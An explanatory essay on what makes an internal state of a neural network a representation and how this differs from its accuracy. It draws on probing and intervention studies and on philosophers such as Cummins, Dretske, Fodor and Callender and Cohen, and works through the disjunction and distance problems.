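# What Makes an Internal State of a Learned System Represent Something, and How This Differs from Accuracy

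## Internal states of neural networks and the ways researchers read them

An internal representation is a state inside a system that stands for something else. Neuroscientists look for such states in brains, and computer scientists look for them in artificial neural networks, the programs behind image recognition and chatbots. Computer scientists often report that a network represents an animal in a photograph, the location of a city or the truth of a sentence. Philosophers have long argued over what would make such a claim true. This is a different question from how accurate the state is, since a map of Paris that gets many streets wrong is still a map of Paris.

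### From input to output

A neural network is a chain of calculations that turns one list of numbers into another. The stages of the chain are its layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers (a vector), combines them using a large set of stored numbers, the weights, and passes the result on. In symbols, a basic layer computes

h = σ(Wx + b)

where x is the incoming vector, W and b hold the weights, and σ is a simple fixed rule such as "replace every negative number with zero". The entries of h are the layer's activations. They belong to one input, and the next input produces new ones, while the weights stay as they are.

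An image classifier that sorts photographs of animals takes in the brightness and colour of every pixel and outputs a list of probabilities, perhaps 0.90 for "horse", 0.07 for "cow" and the remainder spread over other animals. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) describes how early layers in image classifiers may come to work as edge detectors, while later layers respond to parts of objects and to larger structures in the scene.

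The network learns those detectors through training, which adjusts weights that usually start out as random numbers. The designers choose a loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse. For a classifier, the usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability the network assigned to the correct label. If the network assigns "horse" a probability of 0.9 for a photograph of a horse, the loss is about 0.11. If the probability is only 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. The training program works out which small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes that change, and moves on to the next batch of photographs.

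A language model does something similar with text. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) uses the example prompt "New Orleans is in". The model splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. In every layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from the vectors of earlier tokens to those of later ones, and a small ordinary network reworks each vector separately. Each layer adds its results to the existing vectors, so a single running vector for each token passes through the whole model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the insides of neural networks, calls this the residual stream. From the final vector of the last token, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. It should give "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana"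 a low one. The loss is again −log p, where p is now the probability of the token that really came next. Developers of chatbots add a second phase of training that favours answers people rate highly.

People choose the loss and the data used to train a network, but nobody decides what a particular activation is for. A programmer who names a variable "is_horse" states what it is supposed to mean, whereas the 412th activation in the ninth layer of a trained classifier has no such label. Anyone who says that this activation has to do with horses needs evidence and some idea of what the claim means.

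### Vehicles and contents

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation from its content. On a paper map, the vehicle is the ink lines, which have a width and a colour and which rain can smudge. The content is what the lines convey about the territory, for example that a river runs north of the town. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay by a philosopher for AI researchers, uses the map to introduce this distinction and then applies it to an image classifier. Possible vehicles in the classifier include the activations of single units and directions in activation space, and possible contents include dog heads, curves and fur.

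If a layer had only two activations, each of its states would be a point on a sheet of graph paper, and a direction would be an arrow on the sheet. Moving along the arrow would change the two activations in a fixed proportion. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of activations, so the space has that many dimensions, but moving in a direction still changes the activations in fixed proportions.

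Vehicle and content can have quite different properties. A red line on a map can stand for a grey road, and a pattern of activations can stand for a horse without having legs. Researchers often confuse the two, mostly through the word "feature". *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) collects passages in which the same researchers use "features" to mean parts of a network, joined to one another by weights, and elsewhere to mean things like a cat's eyes and whiskers. The paper points out that this confusion hides the difference between two lines of research. One concerns which contents a model has, such as whether a language model represents causal facts about real things or only patterns among words. The other concerns which of the model's states carry those contents, such as single neurons or directions that cut across many neurons.

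In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding locates the vehicle by dividing the network at a chosen layer. The part of the network up to and including that layer, the upstream system, turns an input into an activation vector, and the rest, the downstream system, turns that vector into an output. Harding's vehicle is the whole pattern of vectors that the layer produces across the inputs of a task. This division shows why vehicles matter to an explanation. The later layers of the animal classifier receive activations, not the photograph, so a horse can affect the output only through those activations.

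### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small separate model that a researcher trains to predict some property from a network's activations. The researcher runs the network on a few thousand photographs with known labels, records the activations at one layer, and fits a formula such as

ŷ = g(w · h + b)

Here h is the recorded vector, w and b are the probe's weights, and g turns the sum into a probability. Fitting the probe does not change the network. The researcher then tests the probe on photographs not used to fit it. Herrmann and Levinstein compare the method to inferring from a brain scan alone whether a person believes a claim. A probe with this formula is called a linear probe because it multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds the results. When it succeeds, researchers can read the property along one direction in activation space.

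In *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026) studied a vision model that tells individual gorillas apart in photographs from the wild. Its gorilla training pushed images of the same animal close together and images of different animals apart, and included no labels for sex. The researchers averaged the activations at each layer into 768 numbers per photograph and fitted linear probes for sex. On gorillas absent from both the gorilla training and the probe's training, the best layer gave an AUROC of 0.91. This is the chance that the probe ranks a random photograph of a male as more male than a random photograph of a female, so guessing would give 0.5. Sex was about as easy to read from the general-purpose vision model that the team had started from, so the gorilla training was not the source of this information.

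Probes can also identify what a picture shows from a language model's activations. *Line of Sight* (2025) studies language models that accept images as well as text. Linear probes on these models' activations sorted pictures into the thousand categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, about as well as classifiers that use the outputs of dedicated vision models.

All this concerns what an outside reader can get from a state. Whether the network does anything with it is a further matter, and Barez and colleagues warn that activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer ever uses. To find out, researchers intervene: they change the state while the network is running and watch what happens to the output. A common way to do so is to add a multiple of some direction v to the activations,

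h′ = h + αv

with α setting the strength of the push. Nolting and colleagues pushed the activations of a photograph toward the opposite sex at an intermediate layer, let the remaining layers run as usual, and looked up which other gorilla the photograph now most resembled to the model. At a strength of 16, the match switched from a gorilla of the same sex to one of the opposite sex for 24% of the photographs. Pushes in random directions did this for fewer than 4%.

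So the later layers depend on something along that direction. The researchers call it "sex", but the name may not fit exactly. They found that the probe's output depended mostly on the face and other parts of the body, but in pictures of nursing mothers it often depended on the infant too. A state that responds partly to infants could still sort adult gorillas by sex rather well.

### Loose and strict uses of "representation"

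Some of the disagreement over what networks represent comes from different uses of the word "representation". People in machine learning commonly call any activation vector a representation of the input. Harding describes this as a thinner use of the term, a synonym for "intermediate activation". In this sense, the animal classifier has a representation of every photograph it processes by definition, so no experiment could show otherwise.

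In the strict sense, a representation is a state that stands for something and can be wrong about it. In an imaginary example from Harding, a language model that judges grammar rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher suggests that the model misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation may or may not be right, but it makes sense only if some state in the model stands for a word's part of speech and was wrong about this word, which a mere list of numbers could not be.

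Landau and Keren say the loose use does no harm in engineering, but they object when researchers use it to draw conclusions about how models capture reality, since those conclusions need the strict sense. Williams and colleagues suspect that the strict sense was implicit from the start, and that people call activations representations because they assume the activations encode something the system can exploit.

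Some AI researchers draw a similar distinction. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) starts from the number of ways to group a network's possible states. A layer with just ten activations, each either on or off, would have 1,024 possible states, and the number of different sets of those states has 309 digits. Nearly all of these sets would be arbitrary. Under the paper's definition, a set of states is a representation only if there is evidence that the grouping is a stable part of the model's own computation.

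In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) review how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use the term "representation". The team includes members from all three fields and accepts that no single definition may satisfy even its own members. They sort existing uses of the term by how much a state must do to count as a representation.

Under the most permissive standard, which is based on information, a state represents whatever it statistically depends on. Activity in any hidden layer then represents the network's input, and a person's heart rate represents their excitement. Baker and colleagues find this standard fairly common in machine learning, where it lets people study the mathematics of activations without first settling a philosophical dispute. One odd result involves cells in the visual cortex that respond where a bright patch meets a dark one. By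 this standard, such a cell represents an edge in the image, the outline of an object and a scrap of texture, all at once. The standard also leaves no room for error. Someone who puts on glasses that flip the image will at first reach to the left for a cup that is on the right. We would naturally say that their visual system misrepresents where the cup is, but its states carry just as much information about the cup as before.

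Other researchers want the information to be usable, meaning that it is relevant to the system's goals, is in a format that later stages could read, or often both. The retina's output contains enough information to identify an object, but in a tangled form that needs much more processing. Researchers typically test for a readable format with a linear probe, assuming that the next stage could read whatever the probe can. Which information is useful depends on the task. For a rat looking for food in a maze, the texture of the walls matters little unless the rat might climb them to get out.

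The most demanding standard requires that the system actually use the internal state. Neuroscientists say that area MT of the monkey brain represents motion, largely because interfering with it changes the monkey's decisions about which way a field of dots is drifting. Philosophers tend to favour this standard, and researchers who study the internal workings of large AI models increasingly apply it.

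Baker and colleagues decline to rank the standards, since each suits different research. At a neuroscience conference in 2024, they informally polled visitors to their poster on which standard they had in mind when thinking about representation and which they used in their publications. The respondents were few and self-selected, so the results are weak evidence. Answers varied widely, but some people thought in terms of a stricter standard than the one they published under, and none did the opposite. If this is common, readers will sometimes take "represents" in a stronger sense than the experiment supports.

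Suppose a linear probe is fitted to a middle layer of the animal classifier and tested on new photographs, half of which show horses. If the probe is right 95% of the time, whether the layer's state represents horses depends on the standard applied. This result meets the information standard and would satisfy most people who require usable information. Those who require actual use would want to change the state and see whether the classifier's answer changed. Even if it did, it is not obvious why the state should represent horses rather than the long faces, saddles or pasture that tend to appear with them in photographs, or why it should count as mistaken when a cow activates it.

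## Being about something and being accurate about it

Suppose a farmer sets up a camera in a field and runs its pictures through the animal classifier. One night a cow walks past. The picture is mostly dark, and the classifier's top answer is "horse". Suppose also that researchers have found a state in one of the middle layers that is active for most photographs of horses, and that it is active for this picture too. Most people would say that the state represents the cow as a horse, and wrongly. This short verdict contains answers to four separate questions:

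- Does the state represent anything at all? This is the status question, and the verdict assumes that the answer is yes.
- What is its target, the thing to which the classifier applies the state on this occasion? Here it is the animal in front of the camera.
- What is its content, or what does it convey about the target? Here it is that the animal is a horse.
- How accurate is it? In other words, to what degree is the target as the content has it? Here the fit is poor, since the animal is a cow.

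One answer can change while others stay the same. If a horse walks past the next night and activates the same state, the state has a new target but the same content, and it is now accurate. If the state turns out to stand for any large four-legged animal, it was also accurate about the cow. If the state represents nothing, the classifier still gave the farmer a wrong answer, but no state inside it was wrong about the cow.

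It is easy to confuse the question of what makes a state a representation with the question of what it represents. In *Untangling two questions about mental representation*, Ramsey (2016) separates a state's role as a representation from the content it has in that role, and suggests that some theories philosophers treat as rivals explain different things. A theory might explain why a state means "horse" rather than "cow" without explaining why the state counts as a representation at all.

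### A chess program's mistake

Cummins (1996), in *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes*, explains the difference between target and content with an imaginary chess program. The program stores a board position as a grid of 64 entries, one for each square. Near the end of a game, only two kings, a bishop and a knight are left. Before the program moves, one of its routines looks ahead along a sequence of three moves, M. The current position is P1, and the position after M would be P2.

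To judge whether M is a good move, the routine needs a grid that represents P2, but it mistakenly builds one that represents another position, P3. P3 is a stalemate, a draw in which the player whose turn it is has no legal move. The program therefore treats the king move M as leading to a stalemate and rejects it.

The target here is P2, the content is P3, and the error is the mismatch between them. The grid itself is a good representation of P3. The same grid would have been correct if the routine had been examining a sequence that ended in P3.

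According to Cummins, the program's design makes P2 the target even though the grid shows P3. The program has a place in memory for the position after M, and its later steps treat whatever is stored there as that position. Cummins calls a mechanism that fills such a place an "intender", a part whose function is to represent some particular thing. The term implies no conscious intention. A visual system, for example, might contain an intender for the layout of nearby objects. An intender determines what kind of thing its target is, but the specific target also depends on the world. In the program's case, it depends on how the game has gone, since that determines which position is current.

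In another of Cummins's examples, a dog has learned to expect food when a bell rings, so the bell produces a state whose content is food. This state is not an error if the mechanism that produced it has the function of representing what is about to happen, but it is an error if the mechanism's function is to represent the sound the dog is hearing now.

Cummins argues that error is possible only if different things determine the target and the content. If the content determined the target, a grid would always be about whichever position it showed, so a grid showing P3 would have P3 as its target and would match it. If the target determined the content, any grid the routine built for the position after M would mean P2, whatever its entries were, and the two would match again. Either way, the program could never be wrong about a position.

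Ruth Millikan doubts that content and target are as separate as this suggests. In *Review of Cummins Representations, Targets and Attitudes*, she points out that a grid could stand for any chess position under a suitable rule for reading it. Nothing makes P3 the content unless the rule that counts is the one the rest of the program is built to follow. So the content, like the target, depends on how the program uses its grids.

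Millikan seems right that content and target both depend on use, but error is still possible. The rule for reading the grid stays the same from one occasion to the next, so an entry in row 1, column 7 concerns the same square wherever the grid is stored in memory. The target, however, changes with where the grid is stored. Content and target can therefore differ on a given occasion, which is all that error requires.

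### Back to the cow

Cummins recalls another philosopher, Jerry Fodor, saying in conversation that a system makes an error when it applies a representation to something the representation is not true of, such as applying a representation of a horse to a cow. So for the classifier's state to be wrong about the cow in the dark, something has to make that cow the target and something else has to make "horse" the content.

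If the content determined the target, a "horse" state set off by a cow would be about some horse, perhaps one in the next field, and not about the cow. If the target determined the content, the state would mean "cow" whenever a cow set it off, and it would be right. It would also be right if its content covered everything that tends to activate it, such as "horse, or cow in poor light". Philosophers call this last difficulty the disjunction problem, and it is especially troublesome for theories that base content on causes.

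The chess program's designer reserved a place in memory for the position after M, but no one did anything like this for the classifier's middle layer. We can reasonably look for the target in the input, but it could be the animal, the photograph, or the arrangement of light and dark in the photograph. If it is the arrangement, and the state's content is "outline shaped like a horse", the state may be quite accurate about this picture. Recording only that the state was active and that the animal was a cow therefore doesn't show that anything in the network was mistaken.

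In *More about Error*, the next chapter of the book, Cummins separates avoidable errors from "forced" errors, where none of the system's available representations would have been correct. Suppose the classifier has states for horses and cows but none for donkeys. Given a picture of a donkey, the best it can do is produce a state that is close but incorrect. Its error about the cow at night is unforced if it has a state for cows and produces it in daylight.

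### Accuracy, truth and usefulness

A true representation can still be an error, as an example from Cummins shows. Psychologists have found that people recognise letters more easily inside words, or inside pronounceable strings that are not words, than alone. Suppose a student has learned both facts but remembers only the one about words. When a multiple-choice question asks for the best description of the effect, the student picks the statement about words. That statement is true, but the student needed the broader one, which also covers pronounceable strings.

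A target can also be something merely possible. If the chess program never plays M, the position P2 will never exist on any board, but the routine still needs a grid that shows P2.

Accuracy also comes in degrees, whereas a statement is usually either true or false. If a grid has one piece on the wrong square, two of its 64 entries are wrong, because it shows the piece's real square as empty and an empty square as occupied. By a simple count the grid is about 97% accurate, but the misplaced piece could still decide the game. Cummins therefore distinguishes the size of an error from its seriousness, and both from how useful a representation is overall. A field mouse that quickly takes every large bird for a hawk will often be wrong about crows, but it may survive longer than a mouse that takes more time to tell them apart.

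An internal state of a trained network can be useful without being accurate. The loss measures how good the final output is, so training can favour an inaccurate state if the inaccuracy improves the output.

How much accuracy is enough depends on the purpose. Nguyen and Frigg (2022) point out in *Scientific Representation* that being correct to within 5 millimetres is excellent for an architect's model but hopeless for a model that predicts the length of a molecule. They also mention that navigators still use Ptolemy's ancient model of the heavens because it gives roughly the right positions of stars and planets in the night sky, though it is badly wrong about why they appear there.

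### What philosophers of science ask of a theory

Scientific models are useful for studying these questions because people seldom doubt that a model represents something. To find out how powerful a ship's engine needs to be, engineers can tow a small model of the ship through a tank and measure the resistance. What makes the model a representation of that ship? Callender and Cohen (2006), in *There Is No Special Problem About Scientific Representation*, call this the constitution question. They complain that their colleagues often confuse it with the question of what makes a representation correct.

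Callender and Cohen take their example from the story of Paul Revere, who waited for a signal from a Boston church about the route of the British troops. One lantern would mean that they were coming by land, and two by sea. Callender and Cohen imagine that the British come by sea but Revere's friend hangs only one lantern. Revere forms a false belief, but the lantern is still a signal about the British route.

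Nguyen and Frigg give a more everyday example. A shipbuilder who has no plans of a ship and could not measure it uses an empty barrel as a model of it. When the ship comes into view, the barrel turns out to be a bad model because its shape is nothing like the ship's, but it was still a model of that ship. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) likewise lists standards of accuracy as a separate problem from what makes something a representation.

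These philosophers test theories of representation against several conditions, and three of them carry over to neural networks.

A theory of representation must allow for misrepresentation, so it fails if it implies that every inaccurate representation represents nothing. J. J. Thomson's plum pudding model was wrong about where the electric charge is in an atom, but it was still a model of the atom. Likewise, a theory on which a state represents a horse only when a horse is present cannot be right, because it rules out mistaking a cow for a horse.

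**Representation has a direction.** The model in the tank represents the ship, but the ship does not represent the model. Similarity has no such direction, because if one thing is similar to another, the other is similar to it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* reports this as a standard objection to theories based on similarity. Statistical dependence is symmetric too. If the classifier's state carries half a bit of information about whether a picture shows a horse, then whether it does carries half a bit of information about the state. A theory built on either relation must add something to explain why the state represents the horse and not the other way round. Nguyen and Frigg allow that two things might represent each other in special cases, and ask only that a theory not make all representation mutual.

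**Some representations have no target.** Chemists once built theories around phlogiston, a nonexistent substance that they thought burning things gave off. Children draw Santa Claus. Callender and Cohen suggest two ways of handling these cases. One is that chemists never represented phlogiston and only believed they did. The other, which goes back to David Hume, is that people build such representations out of parts that do have targets, as the idea of a unicorn combines a horse and a horn. A language model continuing a story about Santa Claus raises the same difficulty, since there is no Santa to compare its states with.

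### The priority argument

Callender and Cohen describe the question of whether one thing represents another as "prior to" the question of whether it represents it truly. Nguyen and Frigg call their version of the constitution question "conceptually prior" to the question about accuracy. In the terms used here, the reasoning behind these claims runs as follows:

1. Accuracy is the degree to which a target is as a content has it.
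2. So a state that lacks a target or a content has no degree of accuracy, good or bad.
3. A state that has both a target and a content represents something.
4. So a state with any degree of accuracy, even a very low one, represents something.

If this is right, anyone who calls the classifier's state inaccurate has already accepted that it represents something, so inaccuracy cannot be a reason to deny that it does.

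Accuracy seems to be a comparison of a content with a target, since many things fit one another without either being accurate about the other. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two laptops of the same model, which match in nearly every respect but do not represent each other. It also imagines someone writing down a random equation that happens to describe how rising water temperatures affect the breeding of a fish in the Colorado Rockies. Many people find it odd to say that the equation represents the fish, and if it does not, its fit is a coincidence rather than accuracy.

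The definition of accuracy here is best read as covering only the kind that matters when a state is supposed to be right or wrong about something. People also call rifles accurate, so a critic could reasonably object that the definition is only a choice about how to use the word, and the argument's conclusions do depend on that choice.

An example supports the claim that accuracy requires both a target and a content. The London Underground logo stands for the network but doesn't show which line goes where. The philosopher Gabriele Contessa, whose view the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, contrasts the logo with a map of the Underground, from which a traveller can draw conclusions that may be right or wrong. A map from the 1930s would lead to more wrong conclusions about today's network than a map printed yesterday. The logo has something like a target but no content that could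 fit that target well or badly, so it is neither accurate nor inaccurate.

A drawing of Santa Claus has content, including a beard and a red coat, but there is no real person for it to match. People do call a picture of Santa in green wrong, but they are comparing it with the familiar stories and pictures, which then serve as its target. Without any target, the drawing still represents Santa Claus but is neither accurate nor inaccurate, so a representation need not have a degree of accuracy.

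A sentence such as "Paris is in Italy" is a harder case, because it seems false even though no one has fixed a separate target for it. Cummins would say that falsehood and error are different things, as the exam example shows. Even someone who rejects that reply must accept that the sentence is false only because it has a content, so a version of the argument that mentions only content would still be valid.

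The claim that a target and a content are together enough for representing depends heavily on what it takes to have a target. On the permissive standard described by Baker and colleagues, even leftover activations that no later layer uses represent something, but they could not be wrong about it because nothing in the network applies them to anything. In Cummins's account, a state gets its target from the function that producing it serves, so a state with a target already has a role in the system. The claim is plausible on this demanding notion of a target. It would be much less plausible if a researcher could create a target just by choosing which label to compare a state with.

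Something can represent a target without representing it well. A shipbuilder who throws out a barrel because it is a bad model of a ship must still be able to say what it was a model of. Another objection is that "representation" may be partly a term of approval, like "fair" when applied to a verdict. A physicist who uses an ideal oscillator to represent a pendulum, for example, has usually decided that the oscillator is good enough for the job. This is a reasonable account of why scientists choose the models they do, but it doesn't explain what makes something a model of its target.

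The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the problem of accuracy from the problem of what makes something a representation, but it describes the division as "analytical, not factual". The division organises the discussion and does not imply that anyone can solve one problem without taking a stance on the others. This is compatible with every step of the argument, but it raises doubt about how much the conclusion establishes, which depends on what "prior" means.

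### Three meanings of "prior"

Suppose walkers have worn a path across a field. The path is prior in definition, because we have to mention it to explain what straying from it is, but we can explain what a path is without mentioning straying. Yet the path exists only because most walkers kept to roughly the same line, so the walking is prior in what makes it a path. The walking can also come first in discovery, since a stranger might find the path after a snowfall by noticing where other people walk.

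The priority argument shows that representing is prior to accuracy in definition, because accuracy is defined in terms of a target and a content. People can still discover a match before they know that something represents. Someone might lay an unlabelled sheet of lines over a street plan, see that the lines match the streets of Paris, and take the match as evidence that the sheet is a map of Paris. Researchers who study networks often work in this order. They notice that a state correlates with the presence of horses, and only then ask whether it represents them. The argument gives them no reason to stop, though the random equation about the fish shows that a match can be a coincidence.

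The priority argument also does not settle what makes a state a representation. It establishes that a state cannot be accurate without representing something, but a state may still represent horses partly because it fitted horses well on other occasions, such as during training. It could still be wrong about the cow tonight. Since misrepresentation must be possible, a theory of content cannot require accuracy every time, but it can require accuracy often enough or at some earlier stage, as some theories do. Cummins rejects theories that derive a state's content from the cases in which the system uses it correctly, because he thinks they undermine the notion of error. That objection needs support beyond the priority argument.

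Philosophers disagree about whether fit is part of what makes a scientific model a representation. Chakravartty (2010), in *Informational versus functional theories of scientific representation*, describes an apparent conflict between theories that stress objective relations such as similarity and theories that stress what people do with a model. Otávio Bueno and Steven French favor the first kind. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argue that a model with no similarity to its target could succeed only by a miracle. This is a good reason to expect some fit in successful models, but a weaker reason to expect it in everything that represents, because unsuccessful models can represent too.

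But the barrel is an easy case because a person chose it. Callender and Cohen think such a choice is enough, so a salt shaker can represent Madagascar if the people at the dinner table agree that it does. They acknowledge that this explains how models and salt shakers represent by appealing to the thoughts of the people who use them, which leaves open how thoughts represent. They call this second question a "fairly deep metaphysical mystery" and do not try to answer it.

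If the classifier's state represents anything without an interpreter's help, it is like the thought rather than the salt shaker, because nobody agreed that it would stand for horses. Something other than agreement must explain why it represents them, and a good fit with horses might be part of the explanation. Callender and Cohen are not hopeful about theories on which a mental state represents a thing by being similar to it, but they acknowledge in a footnote that if such a theory were correct, similarity would help to explain representation.

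## Correlation and cause as the basis of representation

The number of rings in a tree stump depends on how long the tree lived, and smoke depends on fire, whether or not anyone notices. This kind of dependence is a natural place to look for representation without an interpreter. It can also determine what something represents when similarity can't. A photograph of Judy looks just as much like her identical twin, Trudy, but it is a photograph of Judy, apparently because Judy stood in front of the camera. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* uses this case to explain why Dennis Stampe and other philosophers turned from similarity to causes.

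Two well-known theories grew out of this idea. Fred Dretske proposed that a state represents what it carries information about, and Jerry Fodor proposed that it represents what causes it. These are often the same thing. For example, a state in the animal classifier carries information about horses mainly because pictures of horses activate it. Simple versions of both theories have trouble explaining how a state can misrepresent something, as a small calculation shows.

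### Scoring two labels

Entropy measures uncertainty. If a label Z can take several values, each with some probability p, its entropy in bits is

H(Z) = −Σ p log₂ p

A toss of a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a throw of a fair die about 2.6 bits. The mutual information between the label and a state h is the average amount by which learning the state reduces uncertainty about the label:

I(Z;h) = H(Z) − H(Z|h)

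Here H(Z|h) is the uncertainty about the label that remains, on average, for someone who knows the state.

Suppose a researcher runs the classifier on 1,000 pictures, of which 400 show horses, 50 show cows at night and 550 show other things. The state in the middle layer becomes active for all the pictures of horses and of cows at night, and for no others.

Let Z be whether the picture shows a horse. Since 40% of the pictures do, H(Z) is about 0.97 bits. When the state does not fire, the picture never shows a horse, so no uncertainty remains. When it fires, the picture shows a horse in 400 cases out of 450, which leaves about 0.50 bits of uncertainty. The state fires for 45% of the pictures, so H(Z|h) is 0.45 × 0.50, or about 0.23 bits. The state therefore carries 0.97 − 0.23 = 0.74 bits about horses. Used as a horse detector, it classifies 950 of the 1,000 pictures correctly, an accuracy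 of 95%.

Now let Z be whether the picture shows either a horse or a cow at night. H(Z) is about 0.99 bits. The state always determines Z, so H(Z|h) is zero. The state therefore carries all of that information and indicates Z with 100% accuracy.

No label could score higher. Mutual information is symmetric, so I(Z;h) also equals H(h) − H(h|Z) and cannot exceed H(h), the entropy of the state, which is 0.99 bits here. Any label that applies exactly when the state fires reaches this maximum. If a state's content were the label with the best score, this state would mean "horse or cow at night", and the 50 errors would no longer count as errors, even though the classifier had not changed.

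### Dretske's stricter notion of information

Dretske did not derive content from averages like these. In *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983), a summary of his main book on the subject, he points out that bits measure how much information a message carries, but not what that information is. News of a grandmother's stroke and news of a daughter's wedding may carry the same number of bits.

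Dretske's own definition concerns single signals. A signal carries the information that something is true only if the probability that it is true is exactly 1 given the signal, and would have been lower without the signal. A petrol gauge carries the information that the tank contains petrol if its reading leaves no chance that the tank is empty. Dretske sets aside remote possibilities, such as a broken spring, by treating the absence of such faults as a fixed background condition.

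One reason to require certainty is that information should survive copying. Suppose the threshold were 0.9. A message might make it 0.91 probable that a second message is correct, and the second might make a fire 0.91 probable. The probability of a fire given the first message could then be only about 0.83, so the information would be lost even though each step met the threshold. Another reason is that any lower threshold looks arbitrary. Someone who draws a ball without looking from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones does not know that it is red, even though the probability is 0.94.

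It follows that false information is not information, and that the classifier's state never carries the information that there is a horse, even when there is one, because the probability of a horse when it fires is only 400/450, or 0.89. The state does carry the information that there is either a horse, or a cow at night. It also carries less specific information, such as that the picture shows an animal. In Dretske's early theory, a state's content is the most specific information it carries, so without a further condition the content would again be "horse or cow at night".

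Dretske's definition improves on raw counts in one way. It requires a lawful dependence, so a coincidence does not count however often it occurs. If all the spheres in a room happen to be plastic, a state that responds to their shape carries no information about what they are made of. By contrast, if every horse in the 1,000 pictures happened to stand near a fence and nothing else did, "fence" would score as well as "horse", and the scores could not show which of the two the state depended on.

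### The disjunction problem

Fodor's starting point has the same difficulty. On what he calls the crude causal theory, a symbol in the mind stands for whatever reliably causes it. In *Covariance II* (1989), Cummins imagines a cat named Graycat that sets off someone's symbol for dogs. We want to call this a mistake, but since Graycat caused the symbol, the theory gives us a better reason to say that the symbol means "dog or Graycat". This is the same disjunction problem that arose for the cow in the farmer's field.

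Fodor argued in 1984 that a symbol always correlates better with "this or that" than with either alone. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, show that this depends on the measure of correlation. The claim holds for the probability of the content given the state, since "horse or cow at night" is true whenever "horse" is and sometimes when it isn't, but it need not hold for other measures.

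Suppose the state fires for only 10 of the 50 cows at night. "Horse" is now 99% accurate and scores about 0.90 bits, while "horse or cow at night" is 96% accurate and scores about 0.78 bits. So the simpler label sometimes scores better, and under that label the state counts as wrong about the ten cows.

But this compares only two labels. If those ten cows stand side-on to the camera and the other forty do not, the label "horse, or cow at night seen from the side" is right every time and scores 0.98 bits. Cummins points out more generally that a detailed enough description of the circumstances will turn any unreliable cause into a reliable one. Mutual information cannot rule out such descriptions, because a label that exactly matches the state's firing always gets the maximum score.

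The Stanford Encyclopedia reports two objections from Fodor to the obvious response, which is to count only what activates a state in normal conditions, such as good light. First, if only horses activate the state in good light, it might mean "horse in good light" rather than "horse". Second, even if it does mean "horse" in good light, something must explain why it still means "horse" in the dark, where cows activate it too.

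*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, an online dialogue for people who study networks, considers this problem in a network whose state for horses sometimes fires for cows at night. A researcher who looks for a state that fires only for horses will not find one. The real horse state might even seem to have several unrelated meanings, when it has one meaning and is sometimes wrong.

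A reader of the dialogue suggests looking at predictions instead. If someone sees a shape in the dark and expects a torch to reveal either brown fur or black and white patches, "horse or cow at night" may fairly describe what they had in mind. If they confidently expect a horse and the torch reveals a cow, they were wrong. For the classifier, we could check whether the later layers divide the probability between "horse" and "cow" in response to the state, or give nearly all of it to "horse".

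This suggestion is sensible, and it considers what a state leads to as well as what activates it. However, a list of output probabilities can be a bad prediction about cows only if one of the numbers represents the probability that the picture shows a cow. The people who labelled the training pictures decided what each of the classifier's outputs represents, but nobody did this for its middle layers.

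### The distance problem

When a horse activates the classifier's state, the horse affects the light, the light affects the camera's pixels, and the pixels affect the state. The distance problem, which Roche and Sober call the distality problem, is to explain why the state should represent the horse rather than the light or the pixels, when all three are among its causes.

In the classifier, the same pixels always produce the same state, so knowing the pixels removes all uncertainty about the state. The pixels therefore share the full 0.99 bits with it, compared with 0.74 for the presence of a horse. Nothing farther away can share more information with the state than the pixels do, because it can affect the state only through them.

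The same difficulty arises with brains. Roche and Sober quote an example from Marc Artiga and Miguel Ángel Sebastián about an area of the human brain that responds strongly to faces. Earlier stages of the visual system also respond when a face is present, and they are closer to the area in the chain of causes than the face is. Under a theory that defines representation by the strongest statistical dependence, the area would probably represent activity elsewhere in the brain rather than faces.

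It works better here to measure how probable each cause is, given that the state has fired. The probability of a horse is 89%, while each exact pattern of pixels has a probability of only 1 in 450 if no two of the pictures are identical. But "horse or cow at night" always scores higher than "horse" on this measure, and the group of all patterns that activate the state has a probability of 100%.

Roche and Sober tested seven basic rules for deriving content from probabilities, along with 240 combinations of them. Some can handle the disjunction problem and some the distance problem, but none can handle both. A rule based on mutual information also fails on the distance problem. They found one rule, based on the squares of probabilities, that passes both tests, but it looks contrived. It also fails a stricter test in which both candidate causes make the state more likely, as horses and cows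 at night do in the original example. A rule passes their two main tests if it gives the right answer in some possible case, so passing is little evidence that the rule is correct, though failing is a serious problem. They still think the search for a purely probabilistic theory should continue.

Cummins describes another answer, which comes from Dretske's later work. A bacterium might avoid oxygen-rich water by using both a magnetic sensor and a temperature sensor. If either sensor can activate an inner state, that state depends on "one sensor or the other" rather than on one sensor alone. If the creature can also learn, new signals can replace old ones, so there is no fixed list of signals for the state to represent, and only the distant condition stays the same.

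For a classifier, this answer works at most during training, while the state can still come to respond to new patterns of pixels. Once training ends, the weights stop changing, and the set of patterns that activate the state is fixed, however large. The answer would then help only if the state's history still counts toward its content.

### Dretske's learning period

In Dretske's early theory, a belief's content already depended on history, because it was the kind of information that the underlying structure had developed, through learning, to carry. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this with a teacher who trains a student to recognise dogs, making sure that the student sees real dogs in good light and no foxes that could pass for dogs. During training, the student's inner state occurs only in response to dogs. Afterwards, a distant fox may trigger the state, which then wrongly represents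 the fox as a dog.

Suppose the classifier's training set contains the 400 horses and the 550 other pictures but no cows at night. The state fires for all the horses and nothing else, so it meets Dretske's standard of certainty. When it later fires for the cow in the farmer's field, we can call that an error.

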